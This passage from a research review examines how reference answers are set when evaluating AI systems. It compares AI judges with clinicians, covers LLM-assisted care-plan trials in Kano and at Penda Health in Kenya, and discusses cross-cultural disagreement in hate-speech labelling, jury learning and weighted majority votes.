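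Newer judges still have this problem. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists about which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (tau = −0.20). *AI Consilium* (2026), which cites the Rwandan follow-up, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on every criterion. This is good advice because Claude was close to the Rwandan clinicians overall but matched them on only four criteria.

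Graders sometimes disagree because the criterion is unclear. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people graded 128 medical answers, many of them in Hausa, a West African language. They disagreed about whether 22 were harmful, and nearly all of those were unintelligible or evasive replies to an emergency. One grader thought that failing to give urgent advice was harmful, while the other counted only harmful content. An AI judge that matched one of them perfectly would contradict the other on all 22 answers. The developer needs to define "harmful" before counting such disagreements as the judge's errors.

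Williams and colleagues question their own standard. They point out that medicine has no complete definition of a correct answer, and that an AI judge may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. They describe comparisons with human experts as "at best sub-optimal, if not profoundly flawed". The preprint of *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* suggested that the idea of correctness in clinical AI assessment might need rethinking, because it relies on very inconsistent clinicians.

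Those doubts are justified, but they don't show that the AI judges are right. The judges agreed with each other more than the clinicians did (an average kappa of 0.53), but they could still all miss the same demographic bias. Trials with real patients can settle some of these questions, but not whether an answer was biased or suited to a particular clinic.

### AI judges with a local reference answer

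The Rwandan judges had criteria but no reference answer. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tried supplying one. Pairs of South African specialists studied 300 hospital cases, agreed on their own diagnoses and then scored other diagnoses against those. Three AI judges did the same scoring, using the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning as the reference.

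The AI judges' scores were too low on average until the researchers adjusted them to the specialists' scale, but the judges agreed more closely with the original specialists on how to rank the diagnoses than a second group of specialists did. Of the diagnoses that the original specialists considered risky for the patient, the jury of AI judges rated 4.2% as much safer, while the second group rated 16.7% that way. The second group scored only 30 diagnoses, so its figures are very uncertain.

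The Rwandan study also used two of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having a local answer to compare with may explain much of their better performance, although judging a diagnosis is also a narrower task than judging advice. This result suggests that developers could save money by having local clinicians write the reference answers and AI judges apply them, but the judges would then repeat any mistakes in those answers.

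Rouillard and colleagues also looked at individual cases where an AI judge rated the danger much lower than the specialists had. In one, the specialists had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis because they had overlooked it on the list. In another, the specialists were worried because a stroke patient was young, but the AI judges' input did not include the patient's age.

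## Clinic trials in Nigeria and Kenya where different measures gave different verdicts

The clinicians who graded AI answers in Rwanda and Kenya never met the patients, so they could judge an answer only against a written description. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, that tested whether AI feedback improved health workers' care plans. Physicians who had examined the patients themselves graded the plans, academic physicians graded some of them from the notes, and the researchers also compared the plans with laboratory results. The academics saw a clear improvement, the treating physicians saw little or none, and the comparison with laboratory results was mixed.

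### Two care plans for each patient

The trial covered 660 patient visits at two private clinics between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma and is often the main clinician in an understaffed public clinic. The health worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An AI model commented on the plan, and the health worker then revised it or left it alone. The model was GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

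The patient then saw a physician at the clinic, who examined them independently, wrote a separate plan and treated them. Nobody received treatment based on a health worker's plan. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician read the results and graded the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the AI feedback. (In the first weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the main grades come from 450 later patients.)

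The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said the AI's feedback had helped them provide better care. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of cases, perhaps because each report meant extra paperwork. But in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said the feedback had contained errors.

The treating physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. Errors were only 0.9 percentage points less common in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medication the patient needed fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, but the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

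The form asked whether a plan was completely appropriate "given your own diagnosis", so each physician's diagnosis was the reference answer. In the trial's analysis plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that these physicians had the best information about the patient but could also make mistakes. They therefore recruited the academics as a second set of graders. In slides with the same title, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) use "groundtruth" for both the physician's final notes and the laboratory results, which don't always agree.

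### The same 59 patients, graded twice

The three academics worked at Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, and each had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them graded each of 59 cases, using the health worker's two plans, the treating physician's notes and the test results. The table compares their grades with the treating physicians' grades for the same patients, with changes in percentage points.

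| Measure | Academics, original plan | Change after AI feedback | Treating physicians, original plan | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |
| Less harmful than the other plan | 12.6% | +25.4 | 40.7% | −7.1 |

All four changes in the academics' ratings are statistically significant, and none of those in the treating physicians' ratings are. The last row shows which plan each group thought less harmful. The academics chose the revised plan in 38.0% of cases and the original in 12.6%. The treating physicians leaned slightly the other way, choosing the revised plan in 33.6% and the original in 40.7%.

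Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. This selection explains why the treating physicians found errors in 93.2% of these plans, compared with 64% in the main sample. It also means the academics' 15.8-point improvement can't be applied to the other patients.

The "any error" measure may also miss some improvement. If the AI feedback removes two of a plan's three mistakes, the plan still counts as having an error. This matters more for the treating physicians' ratings, because they found at least one error in nearly every original plan. But it can't explain why the groups preferred different plans.

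A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the groups disagree. Their results differ by 12.2 points for errors and 32.5 points for the preferred plan. If the two groups' estimates are independent, chance would produce gaps that large about 6% and 2% of the time, respectively. The disagreement is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. On individual plans, the two groups' judgements of short-term harm agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappas of 0.03 and 0.06), while their judgements of long-term harm agreed somewhat better (kappas of about 0.3).

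### Two explanations for the gap

Abaluck and colleagues looked through the cases and found that the gap seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled hypertension. The AI feedback had changed how health workers dealt with high blood pressure, and the academics valued this change more than the treating physicians did.

In the published example of the feedback, a health worker had prescribed naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, to a woman with a leg joint problem and a blood pressure of 163/107. The AI feedback recommended measuring her blood pressure again and, if it was still high, starting or adjusting blood pressure medication before giving the painkiller.

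One explanation is that the academics, who had more training than the treating physicians, understood the long-term danger better. Hypertension often causes no symptoms for years before it leads to a stroke or heart failure. A doctor treating a sore leg may give too little weight to a stroke that could happen ten years later.

The other is that the treating physicians knew more about the patient. Treating hypertension usually means taking tablets every day for years. A physician who has just talked to the woman may know she can't afford them or came only for her leg. Then adding the drug to her plan would improve the notes without improving her health.

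The treating physicians may also have been following the clinics' usual practice rather than judging each patient individually. The researchers instructed the AI model that return visits are rare and that hypertension is "a low priority", to address only if there are signs of a severe heart condition. The feedback about the woman's leg does not seem to have followed these instructions. If the physicians shared the clinics' priorities, they would have given little credit for blood pressure treatment, whatever they knew about the patient.

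Disagreement about long-term risk seems to explain only part of the gap. The academics reported a serious error by the treating physician in only 2 encounters, so they can't have thought that the physicians were often ignoring dangerous blood pressure. The two groups also differed little on long-term harm (falls of 8.4 and 6.5 points), where a disagreement about hypertension should be clearest.

The trial compares graders who had firsthand evidence with graders who had written records, not local experts with foreign ones, since both groups worked in Kano. But the groups also differed in training, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two differences. A third group could help separate them if it consisted of physicians from the same clinics reading notes about patients they had never met. If these physicians agreed with the academics, examining the patient would probably explain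 the gap, but if they agreed with the treating physicians, the cause would more likely be training or the clinics' habits.

To see how much poor notes had harmed the AI feedback, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated the feedback again. Test recommendations that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Better notes helped, but many recommendations still conflicted with the physician's plan.

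Sautmann and colleagues describe the trial as showing "a gap between chart-based reviews and real-world clinical relevance". That description is accurate only if the treating physicians were right, which can't be determined from the grades alone.

### What the laboratory tests could settle

The laboratory results provide reference answers that don't depend on either group's opinion. The table counts patients whose result was known, including those the researchers classed as negative because they had no relevant symptoms.

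| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Positive results | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Positives covered by health workers' original test orders | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Positives covered after AI feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Positives covered by physicians' test orders | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative tests in health workers' original plans | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Negative tests after AI feedback | 278 | 38 | 60 |
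| Negative tests in physicians' plans | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The feedback led to 22 fewer negative malaria tests, but also to 13 more negative tests for urinary infection and 23 more for anaemia, with only one more case found of each. It did not significantly change how often the health workers' plans gave the right treatment for the three conditions.

The revised plans missed the malaria case because the health worker misunderstood the AI feedback. The feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

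Although the physicians had examined the patients, they ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 people with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary infection. An examination can miss what a blood or urine test would find. By the time they graded the plans, however, the physicians knew the laboratory results.

A developer still has to decide how to weigh a missed case against an unnecessary test. The health workers originally ordered malaria tests for more than half of the patients and covered 13 of the 15 cases. The physicians ordered fewer than half as many tests and covered 9. A developer worried mainly about missed malaria would therefore prefer the health workers' plans. Tests for urinary infection cost about 50 cents each, so the one extra case found with AI feedback cost about 7 dollars, which could be worth paying.

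The laboratory tests also cover very little. The trial took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. There were only 15 cases, so each missed case changes the detection rate by almost 7 percentage points. A positive result can also be wrong. None of the three tests is relevant to hypertension, so the results couldn't settle the main disagreement between the academics and the treating physicians.

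### Who read the records at Penda Health

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a similar tool on a much larger scale. Its AI Consult, also based on an OpenAI model (GPT-4o), checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

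These raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 raters, who came from around the world, with only 29 from Kenya. The researchers told the raters what resources the clinics had, but the main results pool all 108, so they don't show whether the Kenyan raters saw the same improvement as the others.

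*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics. This time, all the raters knew Kenyan medicine well.

| Graders | Where they practised | Had they examined the patients? | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kano treating physicians | The two clinics in the trial | Yes | Little or none |
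| Kano academics | A university and teaching hospital in Kano | No | 15.8 points fewer plans with errors, in 59 selected cases |
| Penda raters, 2025 study | Around the world, with 29 of 108 from Kenya | No | 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Penda panel, 2026 trial | Kenya | No | 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan |

All three groups of graders who worked from records preferred care with AI support, whether they practised nearby or abroad. The only graders who saw little benefit had examined the patients. This suggests that examining the patient mattered more than the grader's country, but graders examined patients in only one trial, and the AI tools also differed. Reading records doesn't always favour AI, either. When the Kano researchers had GPT-5 assess harm from the notes, it found no significant improvement.

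### Better notes and better care

A grader who reads records can easily mistake better notes for better care. Suppose two clinicians each listen to a different coughing child's chest and hear nothing unusual, but only one writes this down. A grader may mark down the other for skipping the examination, although both children received the same care.

AI Consult encouraged fuller notes. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in history-taking and examination, where graders depend most on what the clinician wrote down. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), so some of the improvement was probably real, but the ratings don't show how much.

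In the 2026 trial, six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience in Kenya rated the notes from 2,000 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

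However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a well-written plan might not describe what they told the patient. Agweyu and colleagues also checked some specific decisions and found no clear improvement. Among adults, 4.7% received a new diagnosis of hypertension with the tool and 5.5% without it. Among patients with a high fever, clinicians managed antibiotics properly for 42% with the tool and 46% without it, though there were only 315 such patients.

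### More failures overall, but a lower adjusted rate

The 2026 trial mainly measured whether treatment failed. It counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or had a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of the panel judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

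Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show whether the tool helped.

The adjustment can reverse the result because the two groups of clinicians worked at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Umoja 1, the numbers were 310 and 723. An invented example shows how this can happen:

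| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In this example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because more of the patients treated with it are at the clinic with sicker people. Something similar probably happened at Penda, where the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Most of those estimates are very uncertain because each clinic had few failures.

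### Whether 14 days could have shown a benefit

Only about 2 in 100 patients at Penda had a treatment failure, so treatment outcomes, which Kaul and Khurshid prefer to clinicians' opinions, could improve only slightly. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Halving failures would be a remarkable result for software that only comments on a clinician's notes.

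A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to detect a smaller benefit:

patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 1.5, which Agweyu and colleagues also used, allows for similarities between patients who see the same clinician.

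The raters in the 2025 study found 13% fewer treatment errors. If such errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 13% of those failures, the failure rate would fall by 6.5%, from 2.0% to 1.87%.

| Failure rate with the tool | Reduction | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | About 7,000 |
| 1.6% | 20% | About 52,000 |
| 1.87% | 6.5% | About 530,000 |

(The trial's target was 9,000, partly because some patients always drop out.)

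A trial with 9,347 patients therefore had almost no chance of detecting the benefit that the raters' findings would suggest. Its result is compatible with those findings but doesn't confirm them, and it makes a very large benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

More patients wouldn't solve every problem. One of the trial's researchers points out in the University of Birmingham statement that many of the illnesses seen in primary care get better by themselves. Untreated hypertension rarely causes a stroke within 14 days, so the trial could hardly have shown a benefit from treating it.

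Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. A developer who counted visits to other clinics as failures would therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

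For hypertension, it would be more useful to measure patients' blood pressure again after six months and ask whether they were still taking their tablets. A trial that did this would need far fewer patients than one that counts strokes. In Kano, it could also show whether patients followed the extra treatment that the academics valued.

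## Offensive language judged by people from different countries

No laboratory test or follow-up visit can show whether a post is offensive. When people in two countries judge a post differently, each group may be right about its own country, but a single reference answer can match only one group's judgment.

### Five countries label the same posts

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hate or non-hate. Lee, Jung and colleagues took 980 of the posts from an existing, mostly American collection. They collected the other 600, 150 for each country except the United States, by searching Reddit and YouTube for targeted groups and insults that local people had named.

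The 1,061 raters had spent most of their lives in the country they represented. Five raters from each country labelled each post after reading the same definition and examples, and the label most of them chose became that country's label.

All five countries agree on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agree on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. A system that reproduced every South African label would therefore score 74% against the Singaporean labels.

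Nationality explains less of this disagreement than it seems to. Lee and colleagues also drew pairs of five-person groups at random, ignoring country, and those groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% on average for two countries. The gap between Singapore and South Africa is much too large to be chance, though it may not all be cultural. About 73% of the South African raters were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans, and the researchers used different recruitment platforms in different countries.

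### A slur that changes label at the border

One Australian post complains about special treatment for "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal people. Most annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hate, while most in Singapore and the United States labelled it non-hate. A moderation system that leaves the post up would be marked correct if tested against the American labels and incorrect if tested against the Australian ones.

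It seems more likely that several of the American raters had never seen the word than that they knew it and didn't think the post was hateful. If they hadn't seen it, they don't have a different standard, and they would probably change their answer if somebody told them what the word means. The label could also be partly luck, because one of the five raters can reverse a 3–2 majority.

The countries differ most on posts like this one. On average, two countries agree on 80% of the posts from the American collection but only 73% of those from Australia.

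### Raters from 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the world, with 4,309 raters from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. They rated 4,554 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, and each comment had at least three raters from every region. Half of the comments came from those that earlier raters had disagreed on, so low agreement was to be expected.

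Raters agreed very little about what was offensive. On a scale like kappa's, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 among people from the same region and between 0.09 and 0.11 among people from different regions. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other noticeably more than with outsiders (0.14 against 0.10), but those in the region around China did not (0.09 for both). The title of a 2018 study that Davani and colleagues cite fits these results well: hate interpretation "varies by country, but more by individual".

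Davani and colleagues also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Members of one of the six resulting groups agreed with each other more than people in any region did (0.18), while members of another agreed with each other less than with people outside it.

The examples of regional disagreement need some caution. Raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, and raters in the other four regions did not. But with as few as three raters per region, a split like this can easily happen by chance. If every rater had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, regardless of region, the eight regions would still split four against four 27% of the time.

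### Aggression in tweets from Chicago

Community members can also judge language differently from outsiders in the same country. In their 2026 review, Munir and colleagues say that labelling draws on everyday experience and shared culture. They give no figures for this but cite a study of tweets by young people with ties to Chicago gangs.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of raters. A violence prevention organisation in Chicago chose the first pair, two local people who knew the area's language and gangs, one of whom was its own outreach worker. The other two were social work students. All four labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images for aggression, loss and substance use.

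| Rater | Tweets labelled aggression | Tweets labelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Local expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Local expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% |

The groups differed mainly on aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements about it, the local experts saw aggression and the students didn't. Many of these tweets showed hand gestures. The experts knew which gestures signal gang membership and which insult a gang, but gestures didn't make the students any more likely to see aggression. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more non-expert raters would probably not have revealed this.

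Local knowledge could also make a tweet seem less aggressive. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), from the same project, reports that students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful while the local experts considered it neutral.

A developer who chose raters by raw agreement would have picked the students, who disagreed with each other about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the experts. But the students agreed because they almost always said "no", and their answers were only weakly correlated (0.23, against 0.54 for the experts).

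Knowledge may not fully explain why the experts labelled more tweets as aggressive than the students did. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts did so because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they know, while the students may have wanted to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The students also had weeks of training, whereas the experts received no definition of aggression and used their own. With only two people in each group, the study can't separate these causes.

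### Is disagreement an error?

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as a mistake to correct. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), two raters labelled each of 20,000 tweets. They disagreed on 4,478 (22%), and one of two experts decided each of those cases. In 347 of them, the expert chose a category that neither rater had picked.

This practice depends on three premises. The first is that every post has one correct label. Aroyo and Welty rejected this in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), and Plank argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that labels can vary because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. Whether the premise holds depends on the question. "Does this post break rule 4?" is meant to have one answer, even if it is hard to find, but the correct answer to "Do you find this post offensive?" depends on who is reading.

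The second premise, that a rater who gives a different label has made a mistake, is true in some cases. The Chicago experts admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. But two of the CREHate researchers read 400 of the posts that divided the countries and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective matters such as personal bias or reactions to swearing. They attributed the remaining 18% or so to careless labelling and missing information. The two were judging other people's reasons, and at first they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.56).

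The third premise, that better instructions or an expert will find the correct label, does not always hold. The CREHate raters all had the same instructions and still disagreed, and the Chicago students' training didn't teach them to read the gestures. An expert can help when raters lack a fact, but if they disagree because they have different standards, the expert only adds another opinion, which the answer key then records as the truth.

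According to Davani and colleagues, Basile and colleagues (2021) argue that evaluators should treat disagreement as information even on objective tasks. When people disagree about a millet field, the disagreement is useful mainly as a sign that someone should visit the field.

### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

An evaluator can ask the same raters about the same posts again a few weeks later. Suppose raters contradict themselves on 10% of posts and two different raters contradict each other on 30%. If the self-contradictions are random slips, they create a disagreement on 10% of the posts where the two raters really agree, and hide one on 10% of the posts where they really differ. With d as the share of posts on which their settled views differ:

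0.30 = (1 − d) × 0.10 + d × 0.90, so d = 0.25

In this example, most of the disagreement is real. If the raters had contradicted themselves on 30% of posts as well, d would be zero.

The second check is whether disagreement follows group lines, which Lee and colleagues tested with their random groups. A clear pattern rules out random slips, but it doesn't prove that the groups have different values, because a whole group may not know a particular slur or gesture. The evaluator should also explain the word or gesture and ask again.

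| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters often contradict themselves | Slips, or a post that leaves people undecided | Collect more ratings |
| Views converge after an explanation | Missing knowledge | Use the answer of people who had the knowledge |
| Views stay apart and follow group lines | Different norms | Report each group separately |
| Views stay apart but follow no known group lines | Individual differences | Report the spread of answers |

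Raters don't always notice that they lack knowledge, so an "I don't understand" button can't replace the explanation. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania pressed it for about 6% of comments, while people in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China pressed it for about 2%. The comments were in English and came from datasets widely used in machine learning, so North Americans are unlikely to have understood them least, and some of the other raters may have guessed instead of pressing the button.

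Discussion is another way to bring out missing knowledge. Munir and colleagues cite a 2025 study of content moderation in which raters disagreed on up to 71% of hate speech decisions about a conflict zone, and they say that only discussion among local experts could resolve these disagreements. But people may defer to whoever speaks with the most authority, as the second experts did in Huang and colleagues' pilot study, so each rater's first answer is worth keeping.

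### Scores for each group

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to score a system against each group's labels separately. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which has since been superseded:

| Whose labels | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% |
| Britain | 79.7% |
| Australia | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 78.0% |
| Singapore | 74.7% |

The 78.2% average alone wouldn't show that GPT-4 matched the American labels 6 percentage points more often than the Singaporean ones. Raters in Singapore agreed with each other less than those in the United States, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. On posts where all five raters from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and only 87% of the Singaporean ones. Telling it to judge whether a post was hateful in Singapore didn't help.

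Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers seldom report where annotators live, so few developers could produce such a table from existing data. Researchers mostly study raters in rich countries. Of the 346 papers Munir and colleagues reviewed, 73% focus on the Global North and 10% on the Global South.

### Predicting the spread of answers

A developer can also use the proportion of raters who find a post offensive as the reference answer. If 70% do, a system that predicts 65% is off by 5 points and one that predicts 95% is off by 25, although both would count as correct against a majority label.

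This takes many more raters than most datasets have. If three out of five raters find a post offensive, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) used a dataset in which over 100 Americans judged each of 350 chatbot conversations. In one, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to ask, then asks why the user wants to know. Of 104 raters, 70 (67%) called the conversation safe, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

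The proportion of raters who find a post offensive doesn't show who disagreed with whom. If half of them do, raters may be divided within each group, or everyone in one group may be offended and nobody in the other.

### A jury whose verdict depends on its members

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets the developer decide whose views count. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new post. The developer sets the make-up of a jury, for example six seats with two for women over 50. The system repeatedly fills those seats with matching raters and averages their predicted ratings each time. The verdict is the median of those averages.

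Suppose a post mocks a religious minority. The system predicts that members of the minority would rate its offensiveness at 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and that everybody else would rate it at 1. The developer counts a post as offensive if its average rating is 2 or more.

| Minority members on a jury of six | Average rating | Verdict by average | Verdict by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Not offensive | Not offensive |
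| 1 | 1.5 | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| 2 | 2.0 | Offensive | Not offensive |
| 3 | 2.5 | Offensive | Tie |
| 4 | 3.0 | Offensive | Offensive |

The post and the predicted ratings are the same in every row. If the jury averages its ratings, two minority members are enough to change the verdict because they feel more strongly than the others, but it would take four under a majority vote. So the developer has to justify how the ratings are combined as well as the choice of jurors. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the jury altered 14% of the toxicity verdicts in tests of the method.

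The quality of a jury is limited by how accurately the system predicts its members' judgments. If the dataset contains five people from a minority, the system has little to learn from, and giving that minority half of the seats won't make the predictions more accurate.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, give some reason for caution about filling the gap by asking a chatbot to answer as a member of the group. They told 17 models, most of them now old, to answer as a woman, a man, a Hindu, a politician and so on when labelling Bangla comments. The labels were unstable and sensitive to small changes in the instructions. They count it as bias if a model's label changes with its assigned identity, which assumes that the right label is the same for everyone. In jury learning, the developer could want such a change. Comparing the model's labels with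 those of real women and men would show whether it had captured a real difference or a stereotype.

*Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) also uses a single standard, the labels of experts. It finds that a crowd's labels match the experts' more closely than ChatGPT's do, but it doesn't show whether the people targeted would agree with the experts.

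### Who counts as local?

One of the Singaporean posts in CREHate calls the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Raters in Australia and Britain labelled it hate, but raters in Singapore did not. If the local label is right, the Australian and British raters were oversensitive.

But Malays are a minority in Singapore, roughly one person in seven, and nearly all of them are Muslim. Only about 5% of the Singaporean raters were Muslim. If the five raters for this post were a random draw from that group, there is a 77% chance that none of them was Muslim, so the "local" answer may well come entirely from people the post doesn't target. (CREHate's breakdown of its Australian raters by race has no separate category for Aboriginal people, either.)

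Even a representative sample could produce a label that most Malay Singaporeans disagree with. If 90% of them and 30% of everyone else found the post hateful, about 39% of Singaporeans would find it hateful overall, and the majority label would still be non-hate.

The argument for following the national majority is that moderation rules bind everyone who posts, so they should reflect what most people in the country accept. Otherwise a small group could decide what everybody else may say. But the majority doesn't bear the harm and may share the prejudice.

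People in the targeted group are more likely to recognise an insult, and they have to live with its effects. Munir and colleagues report that raters flag hate speech more often when it targets their own race, which could mean that they notice more, that they have a lower threshold, or both. But members of a group disagree, as the two Chicago experts showed, so somebody has to choose who speaks for it. Some targets also shouldn't have the final say. Another post in CREHate calls the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation, and few people would let a party's supporters decide whether such criticism is acceptable.

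The third option is to follow a written rule. A rule can treat similar posts alike, and users can read it and appeal against a decision. But the people who apply it may still judge posts differently from users. In the study by Wang and colleagues, specialists who write safety guidelines disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations, including the one about Asian people, which the specialists called unsafe. The two groups' answers matched least on whether a conversation broke the company's policies. The specialists presumably know those policies better, so they are the right people to judge whether a reply breaks them, but not necessarily whether the policies are fair to Asian users.

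The best choice of rater therefore depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Policy specialists can say whether a post breaks a rule, people who know the slang can say what the post means, and a representative sample can show how many people in a country object to it. To find out whether a system protects a minority, the developer has to ask members of that minority and report their answers separately. For the Singaporean post, this would mean recruiting extra Malay raters, since a representative sample of 100 people would include only about 14.

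Knowing that groups differ in what they find offensive isn't enough to decide what a platform should remove. Davani and colleagues warn against using their results to set moderation policy, and they don't treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

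## Methods for weighting local experts against generalists

When raters disagree about a question with one right answer, such as whether a plot was farmed last year, developers have to turn their labels into a single reference answer. They usually follow the majority, which can produce a wrong answer if the only rater who knows the district is outnumbered.

### Votes weighted by accuracy

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. A developer who knows how often each rater is right can do better. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the best possible weights for a yes-or-no question. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

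w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each rater's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is right. The developer adds up the weights of the raters who chose each of the two answers and picks the answer with the larger total. A rater who guesses (p = 0.5) has a weight of zero.

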